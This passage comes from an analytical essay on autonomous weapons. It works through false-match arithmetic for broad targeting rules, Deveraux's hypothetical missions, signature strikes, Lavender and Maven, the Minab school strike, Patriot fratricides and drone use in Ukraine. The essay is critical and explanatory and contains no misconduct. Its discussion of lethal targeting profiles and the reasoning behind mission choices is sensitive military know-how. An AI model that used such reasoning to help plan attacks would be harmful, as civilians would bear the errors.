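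Even a mediocre profile produces a lower wrongful share where few other objects are present. If there are only two, a weapon with a false-match rate of 10% has the same wrongful share, about 2%, as the better weapon in the quiet area. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) accordingly gives undersea warfare as a setting where forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited circumstances. The surface of the open sea may be nearly as empty, but a shipping lane is not. The wrongful share depends on how many objects are present during the mission, which may differ from the number on an ordinary day.

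### Why commanders want broader rules

A narrow rule can fail because the target moves. Deveraux explains that air-defence radars are hard to find and may be spread over large areas deep in enemy territory, so a weapon may have to search for a long time. Long-range launchers and command posts are even harder to find, because they are dispersed and have less distinctive signatures. By the time analysts have located one, checked it and passed on its position, it may be gone. A missile aimed at the old position then hits empty ground or whoever has moved in since. Naming a specific target is therefore not always safer than specifying a class of targets.

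Jamming strengthens the case, because it can stop any attack that needs an operator's approval. Headquarters also have too few analysts and aircraft to watch every place an important target might hide. Deveraux proposes using expendable weapons where people cannot watch, without risking costly aircraft against enemy air defences.

Earlier generations of such weapons were too expensive to launch without precise target data. Paul Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, argued that the ability to do so has little value if the munition is likely to be wasted. Deveraux thinks that cheap drones and reusable drones have changed the calculation. That is probably true for the commander's budget, but the leaders who declined to field LOCAAS worried about unintended attacks, and a lower price does not reduce that risk. The expense of a missile also gave commanders a self-interested reason to wait for better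 intelligence, and that reason is weaker when they can afford to use munitions by the hundred.

The United States makes a stronger argument by comparing autonomous weapons with what armies already do. A commander who expects tanks to come through a mountain pass may lay anti-tank mines there without knowing which tanks will trigger them. The 2019 paper suggests that a weapon that recognises enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a marked minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might even count as an extra precaution. This is convincing where the weapon replaces a minefield the commander would otherwise have laid, because a pressure-triggered mine cannot tell a tank from a heavy lorry. The argument is much weaker if the weapon's convenience leads a commander to close a road that would otherwise have stayed open.

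### Three missions that Deveraux proposes

Deveraux describes several hypothetical missions to show how an army might use broad rules responsibly, under a framework of training, authority, restrictions and accountability. The missions assume much better technology than exists today, and Deveraux expects the first such weapons to operate far from civilians. Three of the missions are specific enough to test.

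In the first, a headquarters prepares a coordinated attack. It watches a few areas with its own sensors and assigns crews to strike there. It designates other areas where autonomous weapons hunt for rocket launchers and command posts. Deveraux suggests the weapons could look for the distinctive traits of a rocket pod, or for tents with heavy radio emissions. Planners would confine the hunt to suspected enemy areas.

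Such targets are rare by nature, so even a low false-match rate can make a large share of attacks wrongful. If an area holds two launchers and 200 other objects that the weapon might examine, a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-match rate of 1% make more than half of the attacks wrongful. A false-match rate of 0.1% lowers that share to 10%. The rocket-pod profile might achieve that rate, since few civilian vehicles carry anything similar. The command-post profile looks much worse, because relief agencies and field hospitals also put generators and radio equipment beside their tents, for much the same reasons as a headquarters does. Requiring both tents and emissions therefore excludes far fewer innocent sites than it would if the two were unrelated. Deveraux accepts that many of these strikes would go unobserved, so staff might not learn of a mistake until the weapons had repeated it elsewhere.

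The second proposal is an aerial minefield, in which loitering munitions circle over a piece of ground and attack only armoured or tracked vehicles that enter it. Commanders could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, and it would leave no live mines behind. This is the most defensible of the three proposals. Most civilian vehicles have wheels, so a good classifier should rarely mistake them for targets, and the errors would fall mainly on bulldozers, excavators and some farm machinery. Suppose the area contains ten tanks, two bulldozers and 2,000 other vehicles. If the munitions attack nine of the tanks and both bulldozers, two of the eleven attacks, or 18%, are wrongful. Staff who know that the bulldozers are on a building site can redraw the boundary to exclude it, which they could not do if the errors were scattered among 2,000 cars.

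The word "armoured" is more worrying than "tracked", because it could include armoured ambulances and the protected cars that journalists and aid workers drive. Deveraux would let the minefield operate unsupervised when distance or poor communications make supervision impractical, but in those conditions the commander may also be unable to switch it off for a column of refugees.

The third proposal is the supply-route rule from the previous section. It lets munitions attack when three or more vehicles are present, and these could be three grain lorries. Deveraux would also let the munitions attack a vehicle they identify as carrying bulk fuel, which could be a tanker supplying a hospital's generators.

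The formula gives a particularly bad result for this rule. A vehicle count cannot distinguish military convoys from civilian ones, so if each convoy is treated as one object, the weapon recognises both kinds equally well and f equals s. The formula then reduces to C / (M + C), the civilian share of the convoys on the road. If half of the convoys are civilian, half of the attacks will be wrongful. A more accurate sensor will not help, because the weapon already counts the vehicles correctly.

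Deveraux would allow time limits that match friendly offensives. That makes military sense, but civilians are also most likely to flee during an offensive, and they often travel together. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with another of Deveraux's ideas, that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones, because many supply lorries fit that description. The rule could work on a road that civilians cannot reach, but then the road's closure would protect them and the three-vehicle requirement would add very little.

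### When the area itself is the target

The United States offered a different justification for broad rules in its 2018 paper. It argued that a weapon does not have to determine whether each object is a military objective, because people can make that judgement in other ways. For example, they might confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. This would be similar to using artillery against an area of land that qualifies as a military objective, which armies already do.

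The analogy largely holds for the headquarters. Gunners who shell the complex do not identify each vehicle and hut inside it, because people have already judged the whole complex to be a military target. In the formula, nearly every object inside the boundary has moved from C to M. An autonomous weapon might do less harm than a barrage, because it attacks only objects that match its profile, while shells damage whatever is near the point of impact. Both gunners and planners must still consider whether the complex contains a clinic or prisoners.

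The analogy with a gunner fails for an area that merely contains targets. The coastal area on the rule card has radars in it, but it also has a hospital, an airport and a refugee camp, and no gunner could lawfully shell all 96 square kilometres just because there are radars somewhere inside. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that Additional Protocol I classes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective as indiscriminate, and that a separate legal test governs when several targets may count as one. The 2018 paper justifies weapons of this kind by their profile rather than by the analogy, giving the example of radar emissions that are not generally found among civilian objects. The case for the coastal munition therefore depends on the quality of its profile and on what else is in the area.

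Deveraux quotes the headquarters example as evidence that the United States had envisioned ethical uses of autonomous weapons. A headquarters complex qualifies as a target because people know what it is. But Deveraux's munitions would hunt for launchers in areas chosen on the suspicion that they "could be harboring" important enemy systems.

Land can also be a military objective because of its position, as a mountain pass may be. The United States suggested in 2019 that a commander could deploy an autonomous weapon against such an area to divert enemy forces from it. The analogy supports this less than it seems to, because a family that drives into the pass an hour later is not a lawful target even if the pass is, and gunners who wanted to keep firing would have to take the family into account.

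The two weapons differ in timing even when the target is the headquarters. Shells land within minutes of the order, while a loitering munition may attack hours later. If the staff leave and villagers come to salvage furniture, gunners with an observer can cease fire, but a munition without a working link will keep attacking whatever matches its profile until its time window closes.

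## What happened when armed forces used broader target rules?

Nobody has published a reliable error count for autonomous weapons that searched a wide area on land. Most of the evidence on broad rules comes from operations in which people chose each target or approved targets that software proposed. Operations in which people chose show how often a broad description fits the wrong person, but not how a sensor would have applied that description. Those in which software proposed targets show how human reviewers miss errors because of bad data and haste, but an autonomous weapon would have no such reviewers. The only direct evidence comes from the few cases in which the weapon itself chose the target.

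### When people chose each target

American drone crews in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia worked under both narrow and broad rules. In a "personality strike" they attacked a named person. In a "signature strike" they attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, such as armed men gathering at a suspected militant compound, without knowing their names. The pattern worked much like a target profile, except that people applied it. The CIA used signature strikes widely in Pakistan from 2008. In 2012 Becker and Shane reported in the New York Times a joke among State Department officials that the CIA would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and conclude that it had found a terrorist training camp.

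From the air, a meeting of elders can look much like a meeting of militant commanders. In March 2011 missiles killed about 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by researchers at the Stanford and New York University law schools, concluded that most were civilians, including elders who had met to settle a dispute over a mine. An American official insisted at the time that the dead were militants.

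Estimates of total civilian deaths differ widely. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants and roughly 2,400 to 2,600 combatants. By that estimate, non-combatants made up 2% to 5% of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that compiled local and international reports, counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period.

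The dispute is partly over who counts as a combatant. Becker and Shane reported that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence showed otherwise. The Director denied this in 2016. Officials had classified intelligence but also a reason to prefer a low count of civilian deaths, while the Bureau relied on reports from places that few journalists could reach. Neither set of figures separates signature strikes from personality strikes, so they cannot show how many more civilians died because the rule was broader.

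President Obama tightened the rules in May 2013. Outside areas of active hostilities, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt, and the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan reportedly remained exempt from part of these rules. In January 2015 a strike there killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, at a compound that American forces had watched for hundreds of hours.

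President Trump's 2017 rules dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and the high-level review of individual strikes. In 2019 he ended the annual public count of deaths from strikes outside war zones. President Biden restored much of the earlier standard in 2022. The Pentagon also expanded its work on preventing civilian harm after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. The operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken his errands for preparations for a bombing.

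The second Trump administration reversed the policy again. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel described a lower level of authorisation for lethal force and broader categories of target. The administration ended the civilian-harm programme in 2025. Presidents had changed the breadth of the rule four times in about twelve years, though what a drone's camera could see had not changed.

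In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that officials said were carrying drugs for cartels, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a Pentagon briefing that officials did not think they had to identify the individual people aboard before a strike. The attacks killed more than 100 people by the end of 2025 and continued in 2026. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many legal scholars reject this claim, because smuggling drugs does not make someone a combatant.

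Officials have released videos of the explosions but little evidence about the boats' cargoes or crews, so outsiders cannot estimate how often the rule led forces to strike the wrong boat. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but its count left out everyone who died on the boats.

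### Zones at sea and boxes on land

Some armed forces have defined targets mainly by location. On 12 April 1982 Britain declared a zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands and warned that it would treat Argentine warships inside it as hostile. From 30 April the warning covered any ship or aircraft, military or civil, that was in the zone without British permission. As written, the warning came close to permitting attack on everything in the zone.

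In practice British commanders still used their own judgement inside the zone and tried to identify what they attacked. The public warning also gave neutral ships time to leave a part of the ocean that few of them needed to cross. The deadliest attack of the war took place outside the zone on 2 May, when a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, killing 323 people. Ministers had widened the rules of engagement to allow the attack.

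That judgement had already prevented a disaster. Admiral Sandy Woodward's memoir *One Hundred Days* (1992) recounts that in late April the task force tracked a large aircraft resembling the Argentine Boeing 707 that had been shadowing it, and prepared to fire. Woodward asked for a check of the aircraft's course, which lay on a line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro, and held fire on what turned out to be a Brazilian airliner. An autonomous missile that selected targets by size, height and approach could well have attacked it. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, later made explicit that a force has the same legal duties inside such a zone as outside it.

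A kill box is an area of land, with the airspace above it, in which aircrews may attack without coordinating each strike with the ground commander. This removes a delay, on the assumption that planners know where their own troops are. Pilots must still identify what they attack and obey their rules of engagement, so not everything inside the box is a target. Coalition planners in the 1991 Gulf War divided the desert into square kill boxes about 30 miles on a side.

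That assumption failed near Nasiriyah in Iraq on 23 March 2003, under a similar form of clearance. A Marine air controller, believing that no Marines were north of a canal, cleared two A-10 attack aircraft to strike vehicles there without approving each attack. A company of Marines had already crossed the canal, and the aircraft attacked it repeatedly. Eighteen Marines died in the battle that day. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire alone and could not determine what had killed the other ten. Its investigators, who had access to the pilots and the survivors, blamed poor coordination over the position of friendly forces. The pilots could see the vehicles but relied on the controller's information about the area, as an autonomous weapon would have to rely on the boundary it was given.

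### When software proposed the targets

The US military's Project Maven began as an effort to detect objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its part in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers on their way home, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

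The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before the Maven software arrived there in December 2017. In the two years afterwards, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) presents this increase as evidence against claims that the software reduced harm. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. But Trump had loosened the rules for part of Somalia earlier in 2017 by declaring it an area of active hostilities, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The effect of the software therefore cannot be separated from that of the broader rule using these figures.

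Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly proposed people as targets by scoring residents of Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 described it in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He reported that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army approved wide use after staff checked several hundred of the results and found about 10% of them wrong. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

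If the 10% held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The 10% is a wrongful share, in the terms of the earlier error arithmetic. Because Gaza has about 2.2 million people, a false-match rate below 0.2% would be enough to produce that many errors. The reported review could do little to catch them, because a wrongly marked man would pass a check that the target was a man. Blanchard and Bruun warn that reviewers in this position can end up passively approving a system's recommendations.

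The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to check the error rate or the review times, so the account rests on the six officers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the organisation's own research, which found that four Israeli digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, from November 2023, Israel had halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat. The change limited the harm from each strike but would not have corrected a wrong identification.

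### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States relied on such software on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

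People approved the strikes, but accounts differ on how far the software chose these targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The Times account seems more reliable because the newspaper was reporting what officials had told it about the system, while The Decoder was summarising earlier coverage.

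The numbers measure how fast people and software can produce targets together, but not how many of the targets were correct. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused speed and scale with military success. In older Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to a 2024 Bloomberg article cited by Air Force Times. The software may have improved since.

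On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The fullest account of the cause is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It is based on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

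The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it had separate entrances and walls between it and the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site became one of the targets recommended for the first day.

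Human reviewers then had several chances to catch the error. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes a process in which intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders had to re-examine more than 1,000 targets within days, while earlier staffs had had weeks or months. Drawing up proposed target lists had once taken hours, but much of this work took minutes with Maven. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about it.

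Whether AI contributed to the strike depends partly on whether staff's reliance on it counts. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. This fits what investigators later described, because the false label was in the database long before Maven processed it. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

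The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN account in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts to save time. If so, the problem was less that staff trusted the software than that they put speed ahead of its warnings, though some may have done one and some the other. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplified failures that already existed, which is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

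We can learn little from this strike about broad rules in weapons, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have given it. The rule behind this attack, to destroy one building, was among the narrowest possible. The failure still matters for broader rules, because planners would take an autonomous weapon's no-strike list from similar records. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the school will be missing from that list.

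Central Command later tightened its procedures. Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the command began using new public data on where civilians are, and that some defence officials privately think a similar strike is likely. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. In October 2026 the Pentagon still had not released its own findings. Officials planned to hold them until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold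 report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while lawmakers in both houses of Congress were trying to force their release through draft defence bills.

### When the weapon chose

The best-documented errors by a weapon applying its own criteria were made by the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path met the criteria for one.

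A British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, judged those criteria too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide rather than on the threat Iraq was known to pose. The board also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked communications that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace.

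Soldiers authorised the launch, but they had about a minute to decide, and the software had indicated that a missile was coming at them. The case shows that an over-general profile can lead to a mistaken launch even with a person in the loop. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a further command.

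The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With about 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged, even a low false-match rate was dangerous. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Both inquiries had access to official records, so their findings are stronger evidence than anything available on Lavender or Libya. However, they concern air defence, where objects are fewer and easier to track than vehicles on a road.

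The Libyan case is famous mainly because of one paragraph in a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2, a small drone that can carry an explosive charge, against retreating troops and convoys in 2020. It described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or killed anybody while doing so. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Human Rights Watch still lists this use only as reported. Without a recording of the attack or the weapon's settings, the case is evidence only that someone may have used such a weapon against people, and it can't be used to estimate the weapon's error rate.

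Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine provide far more evidence, but most of it concerns a narrower rule. Usually, a pilot selects a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone into it if jamming cuts the pilot's link in the last stretch. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found in 2025 that such software could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a strong military reason to buy the software, but the figures measure how well a drone follows a target, not how well it would choose one.

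There is less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout said that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out some attacks without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Investigators can inspect the processor in a wreck to learn what the drone could have done, but this doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose the target on a particular flight. Both sources also had an interest in their claims, since the company was selling a product and the intelligence service was describing an enemy.

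Some Ukrainian developers are more sceptical of automatic targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes one developer, Matviyuk, as saying that it finds fewer than half of the available targets because the enemy camouflages them. His company, Aero Center, and other Ukrainian drone makers also consider the risk of collateral damage too high. His estimate would put the detection rate in the earlier formula below 0.5 under these conditions. Nobody has published the corresponding false-match rate, which a commander would need to know before sending such a drone over a road that civilians use.

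## When do commanders send unmanned forces instead of crews?

Most unmanned aircraft still have a pilot, who controls them by radio from somewhere safer. A commander who sends an unmanned aircraft risks losing the aircraft but not a crew, though the attack then depends on a radio link that the enemy may be able to cut.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous missions

The Pentagon's best-known formula for when to use machines comes from a 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft, which said they are best suited to missions that are dull, dirty or dangerous. Deveraux gives examples of each. A dull mission might be flying the same path for hours to collect radio signals, which tires a crew but not a machine. A dirty one might involve chemical or biological weapons. Dangerous ones include flying through heavily defended airspace and examining a suspected roadside bomb.

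The "dull, dirty, dangerous" formula is a sensible guide to sparing people, but it is not enough to decide which force to send. Deveraux acknowledges that most combat missions are dangerous, so "dangerous" taken literally would cover nearly all fighting. A dull mission can also stop being dull, as when hours of routine surveillance before the Kabul strike of August 2021 led to a decision that needed all the operators' judgement. The formula also omits whether the machine is likely to succeed, how much the target matters, and who else might be hurt.

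### Danger to the crew and importance of the target

An invented example shows how danger and importance pull against each other. Suppose a crewed aircraft would destroy a certain target with probability 0.8 and an unmanned one with probability 0.5. Losing the crew would cost 300 units. The unmanned option costs 15 units, which covers its munitions and an allowance for error. If the target is worth V units and the risk of losing the crew is r, the expected values are

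crewed: 0.8V − 300r

unmanned: 0.5V − 15.

The crewed mission is better when V is greater than 1,000r − 50. Either mission is worth flying only if its expected value is above zero.

| Risk of losing the crew | Attack nothing worth less than | Send the unmanned aircraft for targets worth | Send the crew for targets worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | never | 19 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
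| 25% | 30 | 30 to 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 30 | 30 to 350 | 350 |

If the risk of losing the crew is 5%, the expected loss equals the cost of the unmanned option, so the commander should send the crew, which is more likely to succeed, whatever the target is worth. If the risk is 25%, the commander should send the unmanned option unless the target is worth more than 200. Commanders therefore have more reason to send a crew when a mission is a high priority, because more is lost if it fails, and less reason when it is dangerous.

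This comparison assumes that the commander can send only one unmanned aircraft. Two would cost 30 units and succeed 75% of the time if their failures were independent. At a 25% risk to the crew, sending the crew would then be better only for a target worth more than 900 units. On the same assumption, three unmanned aircraft would succeed 87.5% of the time, which is better than the crew, and at a lower expected cost. But failures often have a common cause. If the target has moved or the enemy is jamming the whole area, the third aircraft will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

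The most serious omission is civilian harm that the commander does not count. The allowance for error might cover a wasted munition but not a dead farmer. Suppose the unmanned aircraft would cause an average of 30 units more civilian harm than the crew. At 25% risk, counting that harm would lower the threshold from 200 units to 100, and counting 60 units would make the crew the better choice at any target value. An unmanned aircraft can also cause less civilian harm than a crew, since a drone can wait for bystanders to leave when a crewed jet is short of fuel.

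The public seems to care more about harm to civilians than such a commander would. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises an experiment in which Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked Americans to compare military strikes. Respondents favoured strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when these were less likely to succeed.

### Cost and poor target data

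Unmanned aircraft are often cheaper to lose than crewed ones, but some are very expensive. According to Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the MC-12, a crewed reconnaissance plane, costs $17 million, while the similarly capable Predator drone costs just over $4 million. But the US Navy drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million. A commander with only a few drones at that price would hesitate to treat any of them as expendable.

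Price matters most when the target's location is uncertain, which is why Paul Scharre argued that expensive hunting munitions tend to go unused. Suppose an unmanned aircraft succeeds half the time when the target is in the search area. If there is a 10% chance that the target is there, the aircraft succeeds on 5% of its flights. At 15 units a flight, the search is worthwhile only for a target worth more than 300 units. At 1.5 units a flight, it is worthwhile for any target worth more than 30.

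A reusable drone that returns from an empty search costs its owner little more than fuel and wear, so a commander can afford to search almost anywhere, even where lawful targets are scarce. Those are the searches in which the share of attacks that are wrongful is likely to be highest, because that share rises as lawful targets become scarcer.

### Judgement on the spot

When troops in a firefight need an aircraft to attack an enemy very close to them, a joint terminal attack controller, a specially trained soldier on the ground, directs the strike. Between 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 of these controllers and the observers who work with them. When a scenario put both the aircrew and the ground troops at high risk, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have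 one crewed A-10 attack plane than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

Macdonald and Schneider published an academic article on the research, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, their 2018 essay, separates confidence, the belief that an unmanned aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Macdonald and Schneider expected controllers who had worked more with drones to have a stronger preference for them. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant. The 63% may not represent all controllers because the survey used a snowball sample, in which participants pass the survey on to others.

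Askonas and Howard, who had directed air strikes in Iraq, object in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (2018) that the survey measured unfamiliarity with drones. They say there is only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of an unmanned aircraft hitting American troops, against dozens involving crewed aircraft, though they concede that crewed aircraft were more numerous. They also argue that a remote pilot can ignore danger to the aircraft and stay to help, while a pilot on board may have to leave. In a reply, CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), Scharre accepts the controllers' complaint that a drone's camera gives its pilot a view like looking through a drinking straw, while a person in a cockpit takes in the surroundings much faster. He thinks better drones can solve many of these problems.

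The critics are right that a preference is weak evidence about performance, and Macdonald and Schneider never claimed that the controllers' beliefs were accurate. The A-10 pilots near Nasiriyah in 2003 were directly above the Marines they attacked, so being present does not guarantee good judgement. But both sides were discussing aircraft with a human pilot. With an autonomous munition, nobody would notice if friendly troops moved or a man dropped his rifle. Doubts about a remote pilot's view of the ground therefore apply even more strongly to using such a munition close to friendly troops or civilians.

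### How danger to crews leads to broader rules

Remote control is least reliable where crews are in most danger. In Ukraine, surface-to-air missiles have made flying so risky that neither side wants to send crewed aircraft across the front line, according to an article in Vertex. An enemy with such strong defences can often jam radio links too. The commander must then risk a crew, give up the attack, or send a weapon that can finish the mission without contact with its operator.

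If the weapon has no communications link, nobody can correct its target-selection rule after launch. The rule can stay narrow for a fixed target, as when a Tomahawk flies to a building's coordinates, but keeping it narrow is harder for a mobile radar. A pilot could follow the radar down the road, look at what had parked beside it, and turn back if the situation was not as expected. Planners who cannot rely on a pilot have to allow for that uncertainty before launch, and the easiest way is to set a larger search area, a longer search time or a looser standard for matching the target.

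The commander could keep the rule narrow and accept more failures. If a narrower rule cut the unmanned aircraft's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, and the risk to the crew were 25%, the crewed mission would become the better choice for targets worth more than 120, down from 200. For a target worth 150, the commander should then send a crew unless the rule is widened. In this example, concern for the crew leads to a broad rule even though nobody wants one for its own sake.

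The defences that keep crewed aircraft out also hinder the survey flights that would show planners which vehicles, clinics and refugees are in the area. So commanders are likely to want the broadest rules in some of the places they know least about. This is less of a problem at sea or in the air, where radar can show much of what is present from a distance.

### Political risk

Leaders differ in how much they mind losing a crew. If a president counts the loss as 600 units instead of 300, the unmanned option in the example is better at 25% risk for any target worth less than 450. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, tried to measure this attitude in George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan, from 2001 to 2013. They inferred each president's beliefs from the verbs he used, and found that Bush's approach to risk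 varied with the situation while Obama's stayed constant.

*How Will Trump Wage War?*, a plainer account by the same two authors, concludes that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to send crews. Drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama. The account acknowledges that part of the increase came from a larger supply of better drones. Comparing only two presidents, who took office eight years apart, can't show how much of the rest was due to temperament.

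Lin-Greenberg used a wargame to test what happens after an aircraft is lost. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three were told they had lost an MC-12 and its crew of four. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

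All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. One also planned to protect future drones with fighter escorts, which would put crews back in danger.

With only seven games, the difference could be due to chance. If three teams would have called for strikes whatever they had lost, chance alone would have put all three in the crewed group about once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had survived. Both samples were American, and neither included the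 elected officials who would usually make such a decision.

Two real incidents are consistent with the pattern. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But Russia may have been angrier partly because this was the second incident. Restraint also has a drawback. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down.

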